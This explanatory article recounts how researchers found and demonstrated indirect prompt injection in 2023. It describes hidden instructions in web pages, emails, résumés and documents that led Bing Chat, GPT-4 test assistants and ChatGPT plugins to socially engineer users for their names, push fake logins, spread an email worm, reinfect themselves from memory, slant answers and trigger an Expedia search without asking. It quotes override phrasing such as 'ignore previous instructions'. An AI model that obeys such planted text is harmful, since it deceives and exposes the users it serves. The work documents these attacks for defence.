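# Kai Greshake and the discovery of indirect prompt injection

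## How indirect prompt injection was found and how it works

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), a model that is trained on text and continues or answers the text it receives. An attacker writes instructions into a web page, email or file and waits for an AI system to read it for someone else. If the attack succeeds, the system follows those instructions while its user still expects an answer to the original question. Six researchers in Saarbrücken, Germany, named the attack and made a first classification of its variants in February 2023.

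Kai Greshake was the paper's first author. He was then at Saarland University and at sequire technology, an IT security firm in Saarbrücken. He now works on making AI systems safer at the chipmaker NVIDIA, which describes him as a former penetration tester, someone organisations pay to break into their systems before criminals do.

### How instructions and data end up in one text

An LLM-integrated application is a product, such as a search chatbot or an email assistant, that connects an LLM to outside content or other software. Before the model answers, the application assembles a single text, the context window. This contains the developer's instructions (which the user normally never sees), the user's words, the conversation so far, and anything the application has fetched from outside. Fetching this outside content is called retrieval. The model reads all of this as one sequence of tokens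 (words or pieces of words) and produces a continuation.

*StruQ* (2024), a paper on defences, gives the example of an application that checks whether an incoming email is a sales pitch. The developer writes an instruction to answer yes or no, and the application pastes the email underneath, with a short heading above each part. But the headings are only text, and the sender can write a sentence in the email that reads like an instruction. Such products use models that have gone through instruction tuning, which trains them to follow instructions, often using human ratings of their answers. An instruction therefore tends to affect the output wherever it appears. Christoph Endres (2024), Greshake's colleague at sequire, argued in a talk to a German audience, *Gezieltes Kompromittiern von Sprachmodellen*, that LLMs do not separate instructions from information, or safe sources from unsafe ones.

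### Direct prompt injection in 2022

Prompt injection was first found in its direct form, where the person using the system types the hostile text. Jon Cefalu of the security company Preamble found that such text could disrupt GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, when it was sorting text into categories. Preamble emailed OpenAI on 3 May 2022, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Preamble kept the report private until 22 September. In a comment on the security writer Bruce Schneier's post *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022), Cefalu said the company released it because the issue was by then in the news and people were using the attack in the wild.

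Prompt injection was in the news because Riley Goodside had posted examples on Twitter on 11 September. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to disregard the request and print a taunt, and the model printed the taunt. Goodside then added a warning to the request that the passage might contain tricks and that the model must not fall for them, but the model printed the taunt again.

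A day later, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) named the attack after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A carelessly written program builds a database command by inserting a visitor's input into a template, so a visitor who types a fragment of command language gets the database to execute it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. Willison wanted the same separation in LLMs, with one slot for instructions and others for data. A reader replied that one GPT-3 model already had separate slots, and that injections placed in the data slot still worked. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted to knowing how to beat SQL injection but having no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection.

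At that point, users could make a company's bot talk nonsense or reveal its hidden instructions, which was mostly just embarrassing. Preamble's retrospective *5 Years of Defending AI and the Vulnerability Class* describes the 2022 flaw as not a critical threat to customers, because the models were not connected to outside systems. In early February 2023, Microsoft announced a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot that ran web searches and summarised the results.

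### The week in February 2023

In the middle of that month, Greshake and Endres went to CISPA, an information security research centre in the same city, with the hypothesis that applications containing an LLM had a security hole. Koltermann (2023) recounts this for CISPA in *Security vulnerabilities in AI chatbots uncovered through successful cooperation*, drawing on the participants' recollections. Endres remembers finding the right people there only a few hours after "Kai's discovery". Sahar Abdelnabi, one of those people, says that the first experiments confirmed the idea and that the group wrote up its initial findings within a week. The public dates are consistent with this account, as Greshake opened the code repository on 19 February and the paper is dated 23 February.

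Abdelnabi said in an interview for CyberWire's *A dark side to LLMs* (2023) that Bing Chat was not yet available to the group in Germany and that they had no programmatic access to ChatGPT. So Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) built a synthetic application for *More than you've asked for*. It was a chat assistant running on text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model, with the open-source library LangChain passing text between the model and its tools. Depending on the experiment, the assistant could search, view the page the user had open, fetch a web address, send email or read an address book. Every tool returned material the researchers had prepared, and none could reach a real website or mailbox.

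The researchers also ran two small tests outside the mock-up. In one, they pasted an article with an instruction buried in it into ChatGPT, which followed the instruction. In the other, a comment in one open file changed what GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, suggested in another file. Neither test involved a search product fetching a hostile page by itself, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not verify whether products then on the market were vulnerable.

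### The Einstein page

One of the demonstrations shows the whole mechanism. The target is a user who wants to know something about Albert Einstein.

1. The attacker hides a short instruction in the Wikipedia article on Einstein. It sits inside a comment in the page's markup, which a browser does not display but which is present in the raw text. (The researchers edited a prepared copy and left Wikipedia alone.)
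2. The user asks the assistant about Einstein.
3. The model calls its search tool, and the application places the article, comment included, in the context window.
4. The comment imitates a new message from the user. It withdraws the question and asks for a search on a meaningless keyword. The model runs that search, and the keyword leads to a second text by the attacker.
5. The second text tells the model how to behave from now on. The user receives an answer shaped by it.

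In the experiment, the second text contained an instruction to use a pirate accent, a harmless effect that is easy to spot. In the sample conversation that Greshake (2023) published with the code in *llm-security*, Einstein's date of birth is correct and only the dialect is changed. An attacker could have put any other instruction in that text.

Using two stages helps the attacker hide the attack. Text planted on a public page has to be short, or somebody will notice it, but the second text can be as long and blatant as the attacker likes, because LangChain ran the intermediate steps out of the user's sight and copied only the final answer into the chat. The planted comment took up 34 of the 1,865 tokens in the context window, or 1.8 per cent. The researchers cited that figure to counter the objection that ordinary content would drown out a hidden instruction.

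It answers the objection in principle, but it is a single example, and the group tuned it. Its 34 tokens were the shortest text they could get to work with the model's randomness switched off. The paper includes no success rates across different pages, questions or wordings.

Hidden text is still a standard way to deliver the attack. Schneier (2025), in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, describes a document shared through Google Drive in which a researcher named Bargury hid 300 words of instructions for ChatGPT in white, size-one type.

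### The other demonstrations

Greshake and colleagues sorted the possible attacks by how the injected text arrives, what the attacker gains and who is harmed. The text can arrive passively, when a search retrieves it, or actively, when the attacker emails it to someone whose assistant reads the mail. The attacker's gains range from making the assistant give false answers to making it send them private data, which is called data exfiltration.

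A model that can load web addresses needs no other tool to exfiltrate data. It can load an address on the attacker's server with the stolen text written into it, and the server logs the request. The group tested this with a planted text that told the assistant to coax out the user's real name and pass it on through a search. At first, the model often failed to ask for the name or failed to send it. It did better once the planted text made it repeat the instruction in its own reply. LangChain discarded fetched text after each answer but kept the replies, so the repeated instruction was still in the context window at the next turn.

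Three more demonstrations used the same few components. In one, a hijacked assistant fetched new instructions from the attacker's server each time the user wrote something, so the attacker could control it remotely. In another, the assistant saved part of the attack in long-term memory. When the researchers reset it and asked it to recall the last conversation, it reinfected itself. In the third, the attack spread by email like a computer worm. The assistant read a message, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the message to all of them, where other assistants might read it. The sixth demonstration targeted code completion, and the attack was considerably less effective when the researchers embedded the planted comment in a larger program.

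In these tests, the model often lost track of what the attacker wanted. For instance, it was hard to maintain remote control over several turns. The researchers expected stronger models to remove that obstacle, since improvements that help a model follow its user's instructions should also help it follow an attacker's. Within weeks, they could test this on GPT-4 and Bing Chat.

### Reading text as running code

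Computer security depends on keeping data, which a program reads, separate from code, which a machine executes. A name typed into a web form, for example, should be treated only as data. One of the worst security failures is arbitrary code execution, where an outsider can make the machine run any instructions they choose.

Greshake and colleagues argued that when an LLM retrieves an untrusted page, processing it is analogous to executing untrusted code. They started from an observation by Daniel Kang and co-authors that models which follow instructions can behave like computer programs. If plain English works as a programming language, any fetched page may contain a program. Greshake's repository quotes a stronger version of the comparison by the writer Gwern Branwen, from a comment under the forum post *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*. Branwen described retrieval as "downloading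 random new unsigned blobs of code from the Internet" and running them with full privileges. Unsigned code carries no cryptographic proof of who made it.

The comparison explains why a warning label on the data does so little, as Goodside had already found. But it has limits, because a processor executes every valid instruction exactly, while text-davinci-003 often stopped partway through the attacker's task. A hijacked model can do only what its tools allow, so much of the danger depends on what developers connect to it. The worm needed an address book and permission to send mail. An assistant with neither could still have given its user false information, but it could not have spread the worm.

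### How much of it was new

The group claimed to have found a new way of delivering prompt injections, with new victims and new consequences. Its paper cites earlier work on the direct form, and the group did not claim to have discovered the underlying weakness.

An episode in September 2022 had come close to indirect prompt injection. A recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet mentioning remote work, and Willison recorded that strangers promptly took it over by writing hostile tweets. The bot read text from people its operator did not control, but there was no separate user to harm because the replies went to the people who wrote those tweets.

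Bing Chat came even closer to indirect prompt injection, by accident. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, reported on 15 February that Marvin von Hagen, a student who had extracted the chatbot's confidential rules and tweeted about them, had asked it for an honest opinion of him. It searched the web for his name, found the tweets, called him a potential threat and wrote that its rules mattered more than not harming him. Greshake and colleagues cite a similar failure, in which Bing Chat turned hostile after reading a user's critical post, and say it can be seen as an indirect prompt injection. The von Hagen exchange fits that description only loosely, because nobody had planted an instruction and his question had itself asked the chatbot to weigh its rules against harming him. Still, text from the open web had probably changed how a commercial product treated its user, about a week before the paper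 appeared.

In a later version of the paper, the researchers called it "a grey area" whether they had found a completely undiscovered vulnerability, since everyone knew by then that prompts steer LLMs easily. Branwen's comment, from the same month, suggests that others were thinking of the idea too. The Saarbrücken group can fairly claim to have turned it into a defined attack, with working demonstrations that others could run. BSI's *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023), a warning from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, dates the first academic discussion of the vulnerability to that February and cites their paper.

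Greshake, Abdelnabi and Endres share the credit with Shailesh Mishra of Saarland University and the CISPA professors Thorsten Holz and Mario Fritz. Koltermann calls Greshake "one of the first authors", and the order of names supports this. Greshake is listed first in the February version, and Abdelnabi is first in the version published that November, *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Abdelnabi, Greshake and colleagues, 2023).

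## Tests on Bing Chat, GPT-4 and GitHub Copilot in spring 2023

After the first paper appeared in February 2023, the Saarbrücken group got access to Bing Chat. By about 1 March, Greshake had published a working attack on it. The attack used Microsoft's Edge browser, where users could open the chatbot in a sidebar and let it read the open page. Greshake made a web page with instructions in font size zero, which visitors could not see but Bing Chat could read. When a user started a conversation in the sidebar, the chatbot answered in a pirate accent, tried to find out the user's name and offered a link containing the name. Clicking the link would have sent the name to the attacker.

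The user did not have to mention the page. The accent only made the takeover obvious, and a real attacker would have left it out. Simon Willison linked to the demonstration in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*, a post on his weblog, and called it "a really clever attack".

Greshake explained the mechanism to Motherboard, Vice's technology section, for the article *Hackers Can Turn Bing's AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*. Users had to opt in to let Bing read web pages. Bing then inserted some content from the current tab when a conversation began, though Microsoft had not made clear how that content was chosen. An attacker's planted text stayed active until the user cleared the conversation and closed the page. The attacker could plant it on someone else's page by posting a comment.

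Microsoft told Motherboard that it was taking action to protect customers and that the technique was "viable only in the preview version of Edge". Greshake likewise wrote in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, an essay of 21 March 2023, that Bing could see the current page in the development versions of Edge. Most Edge users were therefore not exposed to this attack.

But Bing Chat also read pages that it found through search. The essay shows a conversation in which it came across Vice's article and began to imitate the attack described there. Greshake wrote that the article contained no injection. However, the article quotes several lines of the planted text, which may have been enough to trigger the imitation.

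Microsoft also stopped Bing from reading pages hosted on github.io, where the demonstration was. The attack still worked when readers downloaded the page and opened it from their own computer. Greshake inferred that Bing's outer filter checked what users typed and what the chatbot answered, but not the text of web pages. By then, Roman Semenov had extended the demonstration so that the chatbot got users to open their bank's website and guided them through a transaction.

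### How the group set up its tests

In May 2023, the group released a much longer version of its paper under a new title, *Not What You've Signed Up For*. OpenAI had released GPT-4, the model behind Bing Chat, in March, so the researchers could test their prediction that stronger models would carry out an attacker's instructions more reliably.

Greshake and colleagues again built synthetic applications in which every tool returned prepared content. Some ran on text-davinci-003 with LangChain, and others on GPT-4 with the group's own code. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0 so that repeated runs would give similar results. The attacks on the GPT-4 assistant worked even though the developer's instructions included a short order to avoid prompt injections.

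The way the mock application labeled its messages probably made GPT-4 easier to attack. OpenAI's chat format labels each message as coming from the system, the user or the assistant, and system messages normally carry the developer's instructions. In the published transcripts, the application passed emails, web pages and saved memories to GPT-4 as system messages, so the attacker's text had the label of the most trusted source. An application that marked the same text as untrusted might have resisted the attacks better.

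The researchers tested Bing Chat by opening local files in Edge and talking to the chatbot in the sidebar. This kept the planted text away from other people but ruled out tests such as the two-stage Einstein attack, which would have required Bing's search engine to index a planted page. They also could not control the model's settings.

To test GitHub Copilot, the researchers again planted instructions in code comments. They had no access to ChatGPT's plugins or to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work.

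The paper sorts the threats into six classes.

| Threat | What the researchers demonstrated | System |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | The chatbot tries to learn the user's real name and puts it into a link | Bing Chat |
| Fraud | The chatbot promises a $200 Amazon voucher and sends the user to a fake login page | Bing Chat |
| Intrusion | The assistant fetches new orders from the attacker, or reinfects itself from its memory | GPT-4 synthetic application |
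| Intrusion | A planted comment changes the code that the assistant suggests | GitHub Copilot |
| Malware | The chatbot recommends the attacker's link | Bing Chat |
| Malware | An email gets the assistant to send copies of it to every contact | GPT-4 synthetic application |
| Manipulated content | The chatbot gives false or slanted answers, hides a news source or favours a brand | Bing Chat |
| Availability | The chatbot stalls, returns no text or searches for the wrong thing | Bing Chat |

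Attacks that made an assistant send email or write to its memory ran only in synthetic applications. Bing Chat could search and talk, so attacks on it depended on what the user believed or clicked.

### Persuading the user

To steal a user's name through Bing Chat, an attacker has to get the user to type it. The planted text for this test began with a false announcement that the normal assistant was offline and an unrestricted one had taken over. The instructions that followed were to learn the user's real name quickly and without raising suspicion, then put it into a link to send it out. The link's label had to suit the conversation, such as the name of a news channel if the user was asking about the news. The last line was written as though the chatbot had already agreed.

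Bing Chat had no script for the conversation, so it had to work out how to bring up the user's name. In February, text-davinci-003 had often failed even to ask for it. The researchers observed that models could come up with their own techniques for social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up information or access. An attacker with a model like GPT-4 could state an aim and leave the model to adapt its approach to each victim.

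Other planted texts were closer to a script. One had the chatbot warn users that they would lose access to Bing Chat unless they clicked a link to confirm their Microsoft account. Another had the chatbot include the attacker's link among its search results without urging users to click it. In the published example, the first two links are genuine and the last one is the attacker's. Greshake showed another scam to a reporter for MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023). The chatbot produced text that made it look as if a Microsoft employee was selling discounted products, in an attempt to get the user's credit card details.

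All these attacks needed the user to click or type something. In *Compromising LLMs*, the slides for a talk at the security conference Black Hat in August 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described a way to steal data without a click. Some chat interfaces load images from web addresses. If a hijacked model writes an image address that contains private data, the interface sends the data to the attacker's server when it requests the image.

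### The email that copies itself

The self-spreading email was tested on the GPT-4 application. It came from a fictional contact called Trucy and contained a party invitation, along with instructions for any digital assistant that read it to write to everyone in the address book and include the same instructions. A bracketed note, made to look like a system message, said the user had configured the assistant to obey Trucy's emails immediately and to report nothing until it had finished.

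In the test, the user asked the assistant to check for new email. The model called the mail tool and received Trucy's message. It then requested the address book, which held three contacts, and sent each of them an email containing the full message. It replied to the user only after sending these emails, saying that it had followed the instructions in Trucy's email and written to all the contacts.

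The attack needed no conventional software bug, because the assistant used only abilities that an email assistant ordinarily has. This makes the attack hard to remove by fixing the program, although requiring the user to approve each outgoing message would have interrupted it.

The test covered one generation of the worm. It ended when the application confirmed that it had sent the emails, and no second assistant opened one. A real outbreak would also need many recipients whose assistants could send mail on their own. In the March essay, Greshake wrote that very few people depended on the technology yet, but he expected this to change quickly.

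### The injection that survives in memory

Starting a new conversation normally removes a prompt injection, because the planted text is no longer in the context window. In the memory test, the injection survived because the hijacked assistant had already saved the instruction.

Under the heading "last conversation", the assistant wrote a note that correctly recorded the topic as birds but also included a rule to use a pirate accent under all circumstances. The researchers then deleted the session and started a fresh copy of the assistant, with nothing from the attack in its context. When the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, the application returned the note, and the assistant replied in a pirate accent that the conversation had been about birds.

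Here the user had to ask for the memory before the attack came back. Greshake pointed out in the essay that a saved injection could also reinfect a model without any request from the user if the application included it in the initial prompt.

The remote-control attack also worked on GPT-4. The planted text described a fake security feature that required the assistant to check a web address for updated instructions before each request. When the user asked for a summary of a page, the assistant first fetched the attacker's latest instruction, which was again to talk like a pirate, and then summarised the page correctly. In February, the group had struggled to get text-davinci-003 to keep up this routine over several turns. GPT-4 followed it, but the published transcript contains only one request after the takeover, so it is weak evidence of lasting control.

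### False answers and broken searches

In the tests of manipulated content, the attacker tried to change what Bing Chat told its users. One planted text described the user as a liberal from San Francisco who had worked on political campaigns, and another as a devout conservative from Texas. Both instructed the chatbot to agree with the user's views, and neither mentioned Donald Trump or the pandemic. The researchers then asked how Trump had handled COVID-19. With the first text, Bing Chat answered that people had widely criticised his response as ineffective and chaotic. With the second, it answered that he had handled the situation "very well and courageously". Both answers listed mainstream news sites as sources, including CNN and the New York Times for the favourable one.

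In another test, the planted text instructed Bing Chat to hide anything from the New York Times. The chatbot left the newspaper out of its written summary of the headlines, although the Times still appeared among the links. When asked about the newspaper directly, it replied that the Times had lost its credibility. In one session, it cited an article that reported only that Twitter had removed the newspaper's verification badge. The chatbot also ran new searches to support its claim. The researchers warned that this could be more dangerous in more autonomous systems, since a hijacked model could search for material that reinforced the attacker's instructions.

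A third text told Bing Chat to deny that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, and the chatbot misreported an article that it summarised correctly without the injection. The researchers could not tell whether the planted text alone had caused the error, because the chatbot's earlier false answers were still in the conversation. Another test had the chatbot favour one camera brand while appearing unbiased. The group also thought automated defamation was plausible, but published no example because the subject was sensitive.

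The availability attacks made Bing Chat less useful or stopped it from working. Some gave it long tasks to carry out in the background before every answer, and it often timed out without answering. Another used a special marker for the end of a text, which Bing Chat could not repeat. When the researchers told it to start every sentence with the marker, it often returned links with no text.

A subtler attack replaced the letters in a search query with characters that look the same to people but that a search engine treats as different. The search then returned irrelevant pages, and the chatbot sometimes made up an answer and cited those pages for it. In one case, only the year 2023 in the query was left intact, and the chatbot's first citation was a website about times and dates.

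The group also tested ways of hiding the planted text from a filter. They encoded one of the malware instructions in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Bing Chat was told only to decode the text, but it then followed the instructions inside, which surprised the researchers. They had some success placing instructions in an image for LLaVA, a smaller model that accepts pictures, but found that the method needed more work.

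### How much the tests can prove

The results on GitHub Copilot were among the weakest, since planted comments were much less effective in larger codebases. Copilot selects snippets from several files for its context window, so an attacker cannot be sure the planted comment will be included. Greshake expected this to become less of an obstacle as context windows grew.

Someone who persuades a developer to import a hostile software package can already run code on that developer's machine, even without the Copilot attack. The researchers acknowledged this, but argued that the attack posed a new danger because automated tests do not catch an instruction in a comment.

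Some attacks on Bing Chat were unreliable. For example, telling it not to use its search feature often worked, but not always. The researchers noted that a hijacked model's false claims could be so implausible, or its promotion of a link so blunt, that a user would notice.

The paper gives no success rates for the attacks. The researchers explained that a rate would be difficult to measure in a live conversation, where the outcome depends on what the user asks first and whether the manipulation survives further questions. A proper study would also have to vary the topic and wording and repeat each test several times, which they left for later work. They did report that the prompts were easy to write and that many worked at the first attempt, and they kept their original spelling mistakes in the prompts to show this.

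This is good evidence that the attacks took little skill, but the group published no tally of its attempts, so their success rate is unknown. One working attack shows that a product has a security hole, but a company deciding how much to restrict its assistant would also want to know how often the attack works and how many users fall for it. Slides from a seminar at Northeastern University list the same gaps, along with the difficulty of reproducing results on a system that keeps changing.

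For the paper, the group had avoided planting text in any public source that an assistant might retrieve for other users, but Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, did so. He told MIT Technology Review that he had added a line in white text to his online biography, asking Bing to mention cows. A biography that the AI later produced said that none of his awards were for work with cows.

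Popular Science's *Cybersecurity experts are warning about a new type of AI attack* describes Bring Sydney Back, a public website built by the entrepreneur Cristiano Giardina. A hidden prompt on the page could make the Bing sidebar chatbot take on Sydney, an earlier persona with looser restrictions. According to Wired, the site went up at the end of April 2023 and had more than 1,000 visits. The attack stopped working in mid-May, then worked again when Giardina moved the prompt into a Word document on Microsoft's cloud service. It did not work when Wired tried it shortly before publication.

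These cases support the claim that people outside the group could hijack Bing Chat with text on a page. They do not cover the email worm or the memory attack, which existed only in the synthetic applications. The group claimed in its Black Hat slides that "all attacks worked on e.g. Bing as predicted", which goes beyond the evidence here.

### Disclosure and publication

The group reported its findings to OpenAI and Microsoft. According to the slides, it did so once it realised that the attacks worked on real products, and it also informed Germany's BSI. The February paper had already made the general technique public.

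In the May paper, they argued that publishing the details was justified because a clear-cut fix would be difficult, so users needed to know about the risk and other researchers needed to start working on it. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who led Microsoft's AI security efforts, told MIT Technology Review in April that there was "no silver bullet at this point". He did not comment on whether Microsoft had found any sign of indirect prompt injection before it launched Bing Chat. In May, Microsoft told Wired that it was blocking suspicious websites and improving the filters on text that reached its models.

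Abdelnabi and colleagues presented the work as a poster at a workshop of the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning. They published the full paper on 30 November 2023 at AISec, a workshop in Copenhagen on AI and security. They wrote in the abstract that effective mitigations were still lacking.

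## Greshake's public warnings in 2023 and how official bodies responded

In May 2023, the month the group released its longer paper, Greshake put a web tool called Inject My PDF online. It took an applicant's résumé and returned a copy with hidden text added. Someone who opened the copy would see an ordinary résumé, but software that extracted its text would also extract the hidden text. The applicant is the attacker, and the victim is an employer who asks an AI system about the file.

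### Inject My PDF

The hidden text was a glowing note from a supposed expert recruiter, followed by a message telling any automated software that the company had already cleared the candidate. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More*, the tool inserted this text five times, in a tiny font with low opacity.

Avram Piltch, who wrote the article, tried a doctored résumé on ChatGPT with AskYourPDF, a plugin that let ChatGPT read PDFs through an outside service. When Piltch asked whether to hire the candidate, ChatGPT mentioned the recruiter's note and added that "it seems like the candidate would be a strong hire".

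This is modest evidence. ChatGPT disclosed that the praise came from a note in the document, so a careful recruiter might have become suspicious. Piltch also did not report how ChatGPT assessed the same résumé without the hidden text, so it is unclear how much the note changed its assessment.

Hackaday's *Get That Dream Job, With A Bit Of Text Injection* describes Greshake's tests of the method on two other products. The Bing sidebar chatbot answered that the candidate should get the job. QuillBot, a tool that summarises documents, produced a summary about puppies after Greshake added a lot of hidden text containing phrases typical of a conclusion. That attack probably worked because a summariser gives extra weight to concluding passages, so it may not have needed an instruction.

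Piltch presented the tool as a demonstration of prompt injection through PDFs, and Endres later said the résumé trick had started as just a meme. None of these tests used an employer's real screening system, though Piltch thought it "quite possible" that the same text would work on one.

### Hidden text in real résumés

Three years later, *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ to count how many applicants were hiding text. About 83,000 came from a system that matches applicants to jobs and dated from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,000 came from employers' applicant databases and went back to July 2019.

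Their detector first looked for text that a person could not see, such as text smaller than 4 points or nearly the same colour as the page. An LLM then classified each hidden passage as either an attempt to manipulate screening or an accident, like a leftover watermark. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1 per cent.

The researchers call this a conservative lower bound, which is too confident. They estimate that only 86 per cent of the flagged résumés contained an attempt at manipulation, which would lower the share to about 0.9 per cent. To look for missed cases, they read 100 résumés that both this detector and a second one had passed, and found no hidden text. But if one in every hundred of the passed résumés did contain hidden text, a sample of that size would still have a good chance of including none of them.

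The share of such résumés did not rise steadily either. In the older dataset, it stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent from 2019 to 2023, jumped to about 1.2 per cent in 2024, and fell to 0.67 per cent in the second half of 2025. In the newer dataset, it fell from around 1.5 to 1.0 per cent. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, an announcement of the study, describes the trend as "accelerating quickly". That description fits only the estimated number of doctored résumés, which kept growing in the newer dataset because the total number of résumés grew.

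More than 90 per cent of the flagged résumés contained no instruction to an AI system. Most had hidden lists of skills, and others had invented experience or requirements copied from a job advertisement. Applicants were already doing this in 2019, before LLM screening became common, presumably to get through keyword searches. Zhang and colleagues count it as prompt injection, although hidden keywords give a model false information about the candidate rather than hijacking it as Greshake's attacks did.

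The figures in the study imply that only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained hidden instructions. Around 60 per cent of these combined several techniques, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and then to recommend hiring the candidate. Such instructions made up 9.5 per cent of the flagged cases in the newer dataset and 4.3 per cent in the older one. This could mean they are becoming more common, although the two datasets drew on different groups of applicants.

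Software designed to recognise hostile instructions is worse at catching hidden keywords. On a test set of 10,000 résumés, two general-purpose detectors found 5 and 7 per cent of the doctored ones. A third found 87 per cent, but more than 99 per cent of its alarms were false. The researchers' own methods did better because they compared the text a person can see with the text a machine extracts.

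Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the hidden text helped anyone get a job. In controlled experiments, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) added subtle self-promotion to résumés but no new qualifications. An LLM reliably ranked an applicant higher with these changes when the candidates were similar and few used the trick. The advantage shrank rapidly as more applicants used it.

### One plugin triggers another

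A person can still disregard a résumé screener's assessment, but plugins let ChatGPT act on other services, so an injection in one document could affect them too.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, demonstrated this with WebPilot, a plugin that summarises web pages. Piltch reproduced the finding by taking a copy of a Tom's Hardware article and adding an instruction at the end to search for flights from Seattle to Hawaii.

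1. Piltch asked ChatGPT to summarise the page.
2. WebPilot fetched the article, including the added instruction.
3. ChatGPT summarised the article correctly, then claimed that Piltch had mentioned wanting a flight.
4. Without asking for permission, it started the Expedia plugin, which returned three flights with booking links.

Piltch would still have had to click on a flight and book it. But WebPilot was only supposed to read a page, and the page's author had used it to trigger a second plugin that the user had installed for another purpose. The same attack could have done far more damage if that plugin had been able to read email or make payments.

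Piltch wrote that a chatbot might follow a planted instruction half the time or less, but that even a 10 per cent success rate would be good for a criminal who could reach enough people.

OpenAI acknowledged the problem on 13 June 2023, in a statement that the BSI quoted the following month. OpenAI said a proof-of-concept exploit had shown how untrusted data from a tool could instruct the model to take unintended actions. It advised developers to use only trusted tools and to ask users for confirmation before an application sent an email, posted online or bought something.

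### Warnings about agents and sensitive uses

Greshake and Endres wrote a chapter on the security of language models for *KI-Revolution der Arbeitswelt*, a German book about AI and work, published in May 2023. Greshake also warned about careless uses of LLMs in the essay *In Escalating Order of Stupidity*.

Endres set out the group's reasoning in the slides for the 2024 talk. Plugins connect a model to other applications or to the physical world, and one compromised source can affect a large number of users. Companies were also proposing to use LLMs for legal advice, computer security and military work. Endres gave Scale's product Donovan as the military example. Endres concluded that it would be a catastrophe if outsiders could inject malicious instructions into such systems.

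The military example was a hypothetical scenario, and the slides report no attack on Donovan. The danger to agents was less speculative. In one example from the BSI's July 2023 warning, an attacker could break out of the container meant to isolate an autonomous agent from the rest of the computer and take full control of the machine. The BSI wrote that all of its examples came from actual proofs of concept.

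### Black Hat, Bard and Writer.com

The group presented the work in August 2023 at Black Hat, which Koltermann calls the world's largest industry conference in IT security. Willison (2023) linked to the talk on 18 August and described the accompanying paper as "the most thorough review of prompt injection attacks I've seen yet".

Piltch had already tested ChatGPT with a version of the image-address attack from the group's slides. He used a web tool by Roman Samoilenko that adds hostile text to whatever a visitor copies from a page. ChatGPT refused, saying that inserting an image into every response was unsafe. A simpler instruction from the same tool worked, and ChatGPT added the attacker's link to its answer and to later ones.

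Other products did leak data. Endres describes a September 2023 attack on Google's chatbot Bard in which the attacker shared a manipulated Google document with the victim. When the victim opened Bard, the document was automatically part of the conversation's context, and Bard sent data from the victim's Google Workspace to the attacker. The group later told Google about its findings as well.

In December 2023, Greshake and PromptArmor, a company that works on LLM application security, reported a similar weakness in the AI writing service Writer.com. They found that an indirect prompt injection could make the service leak users' documents.

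### The BSI's advice to companies and authorities

Germany's BSI wrote about the attack within three months of the group's first paper. Its *Große KI-Sprachmodelle* (3 May 2023), a paper on the opportunities and risks of LLMs, describes a reader who asks a chatbot to summarise a blog post. The blog's owner, who wants to collect email addresses for phishing, has hidden an instruction in white text on the white page for the chatbot to get the reader to enter one.

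The agency saw restricting a model to its specific task as the only sure protection, but this would remove most of the model's general abilities. Other measures could help in individual cases, including a confirmation button before the model called a plugin, filters for manipulative input, and further training.

The BSI followed this with a formal cybersecurity warning on 18 July, devoted entirely to indirect prompt injection. The agency rated the risks as serious and said it had reproduced some of the published examples. It also described a way to hide the attack without invisible text. A web server can recognise a chatbot's request and return a different page from the one people see, so a user who checks the source may find nothing wrong.

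The BSI asked companies to analyse the risks systematically before they built an LLM into an application, and to assess indirect prompt injection explicitly. They could then exclude insecure sources or have a person authorise potentially critical actions. To limit the damage from a successful attack, they could make actions reversible or run them in a sandbox. In any case, the agency wanted companies to give the model only the plugins it needed.

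The BSI pointed out that human approval has a weakness, because a hijacked chatbot may be able to give the user a convincing reason to authorise a harmful action. The group's Bing Chat tests had relied on this kind of persuasion. An approval button therefore protects users only if they can judge what they are approving.

There is good evidence that the Saarbrücken group influenced the BSI. The group had reported its findings to the agency, and both BSI documents cite the group's February paper. Koltermann writes that the February report led to, among other things, the May paper. This probably overstates the group's role, because most of the May paper deals with other risks, such as phishing emails, malicious code and false information. The BSI itself said it issued the July warning because more working demonstrations were appearing online and companies were rapidly adding LLMs to their products.

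### OWASP's list and MITRE's case record

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of the most important security risks in software. OWASP (2023) released a draft list for LLM applications on 1 July 2023, with prompt injection in first place. One of its example attacks was a résumé containing a prompt injection that made an LLM recommend the candidate regardless of the résumé's actual contents. The entry's references included Inject My PDF and the group's paper.

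In the October edition, OWASP (2023) kept the résumé example and distinguished direct from indirect prompt injection. It wrote that there was no foolproof prevention within the LLM, so it advised developers to limit the model's access to other systems and require the user's approval for privileged operations such as sending email. Like the BSI, it considered human control limited, because a compromised model could hide or change information before the user saw it.

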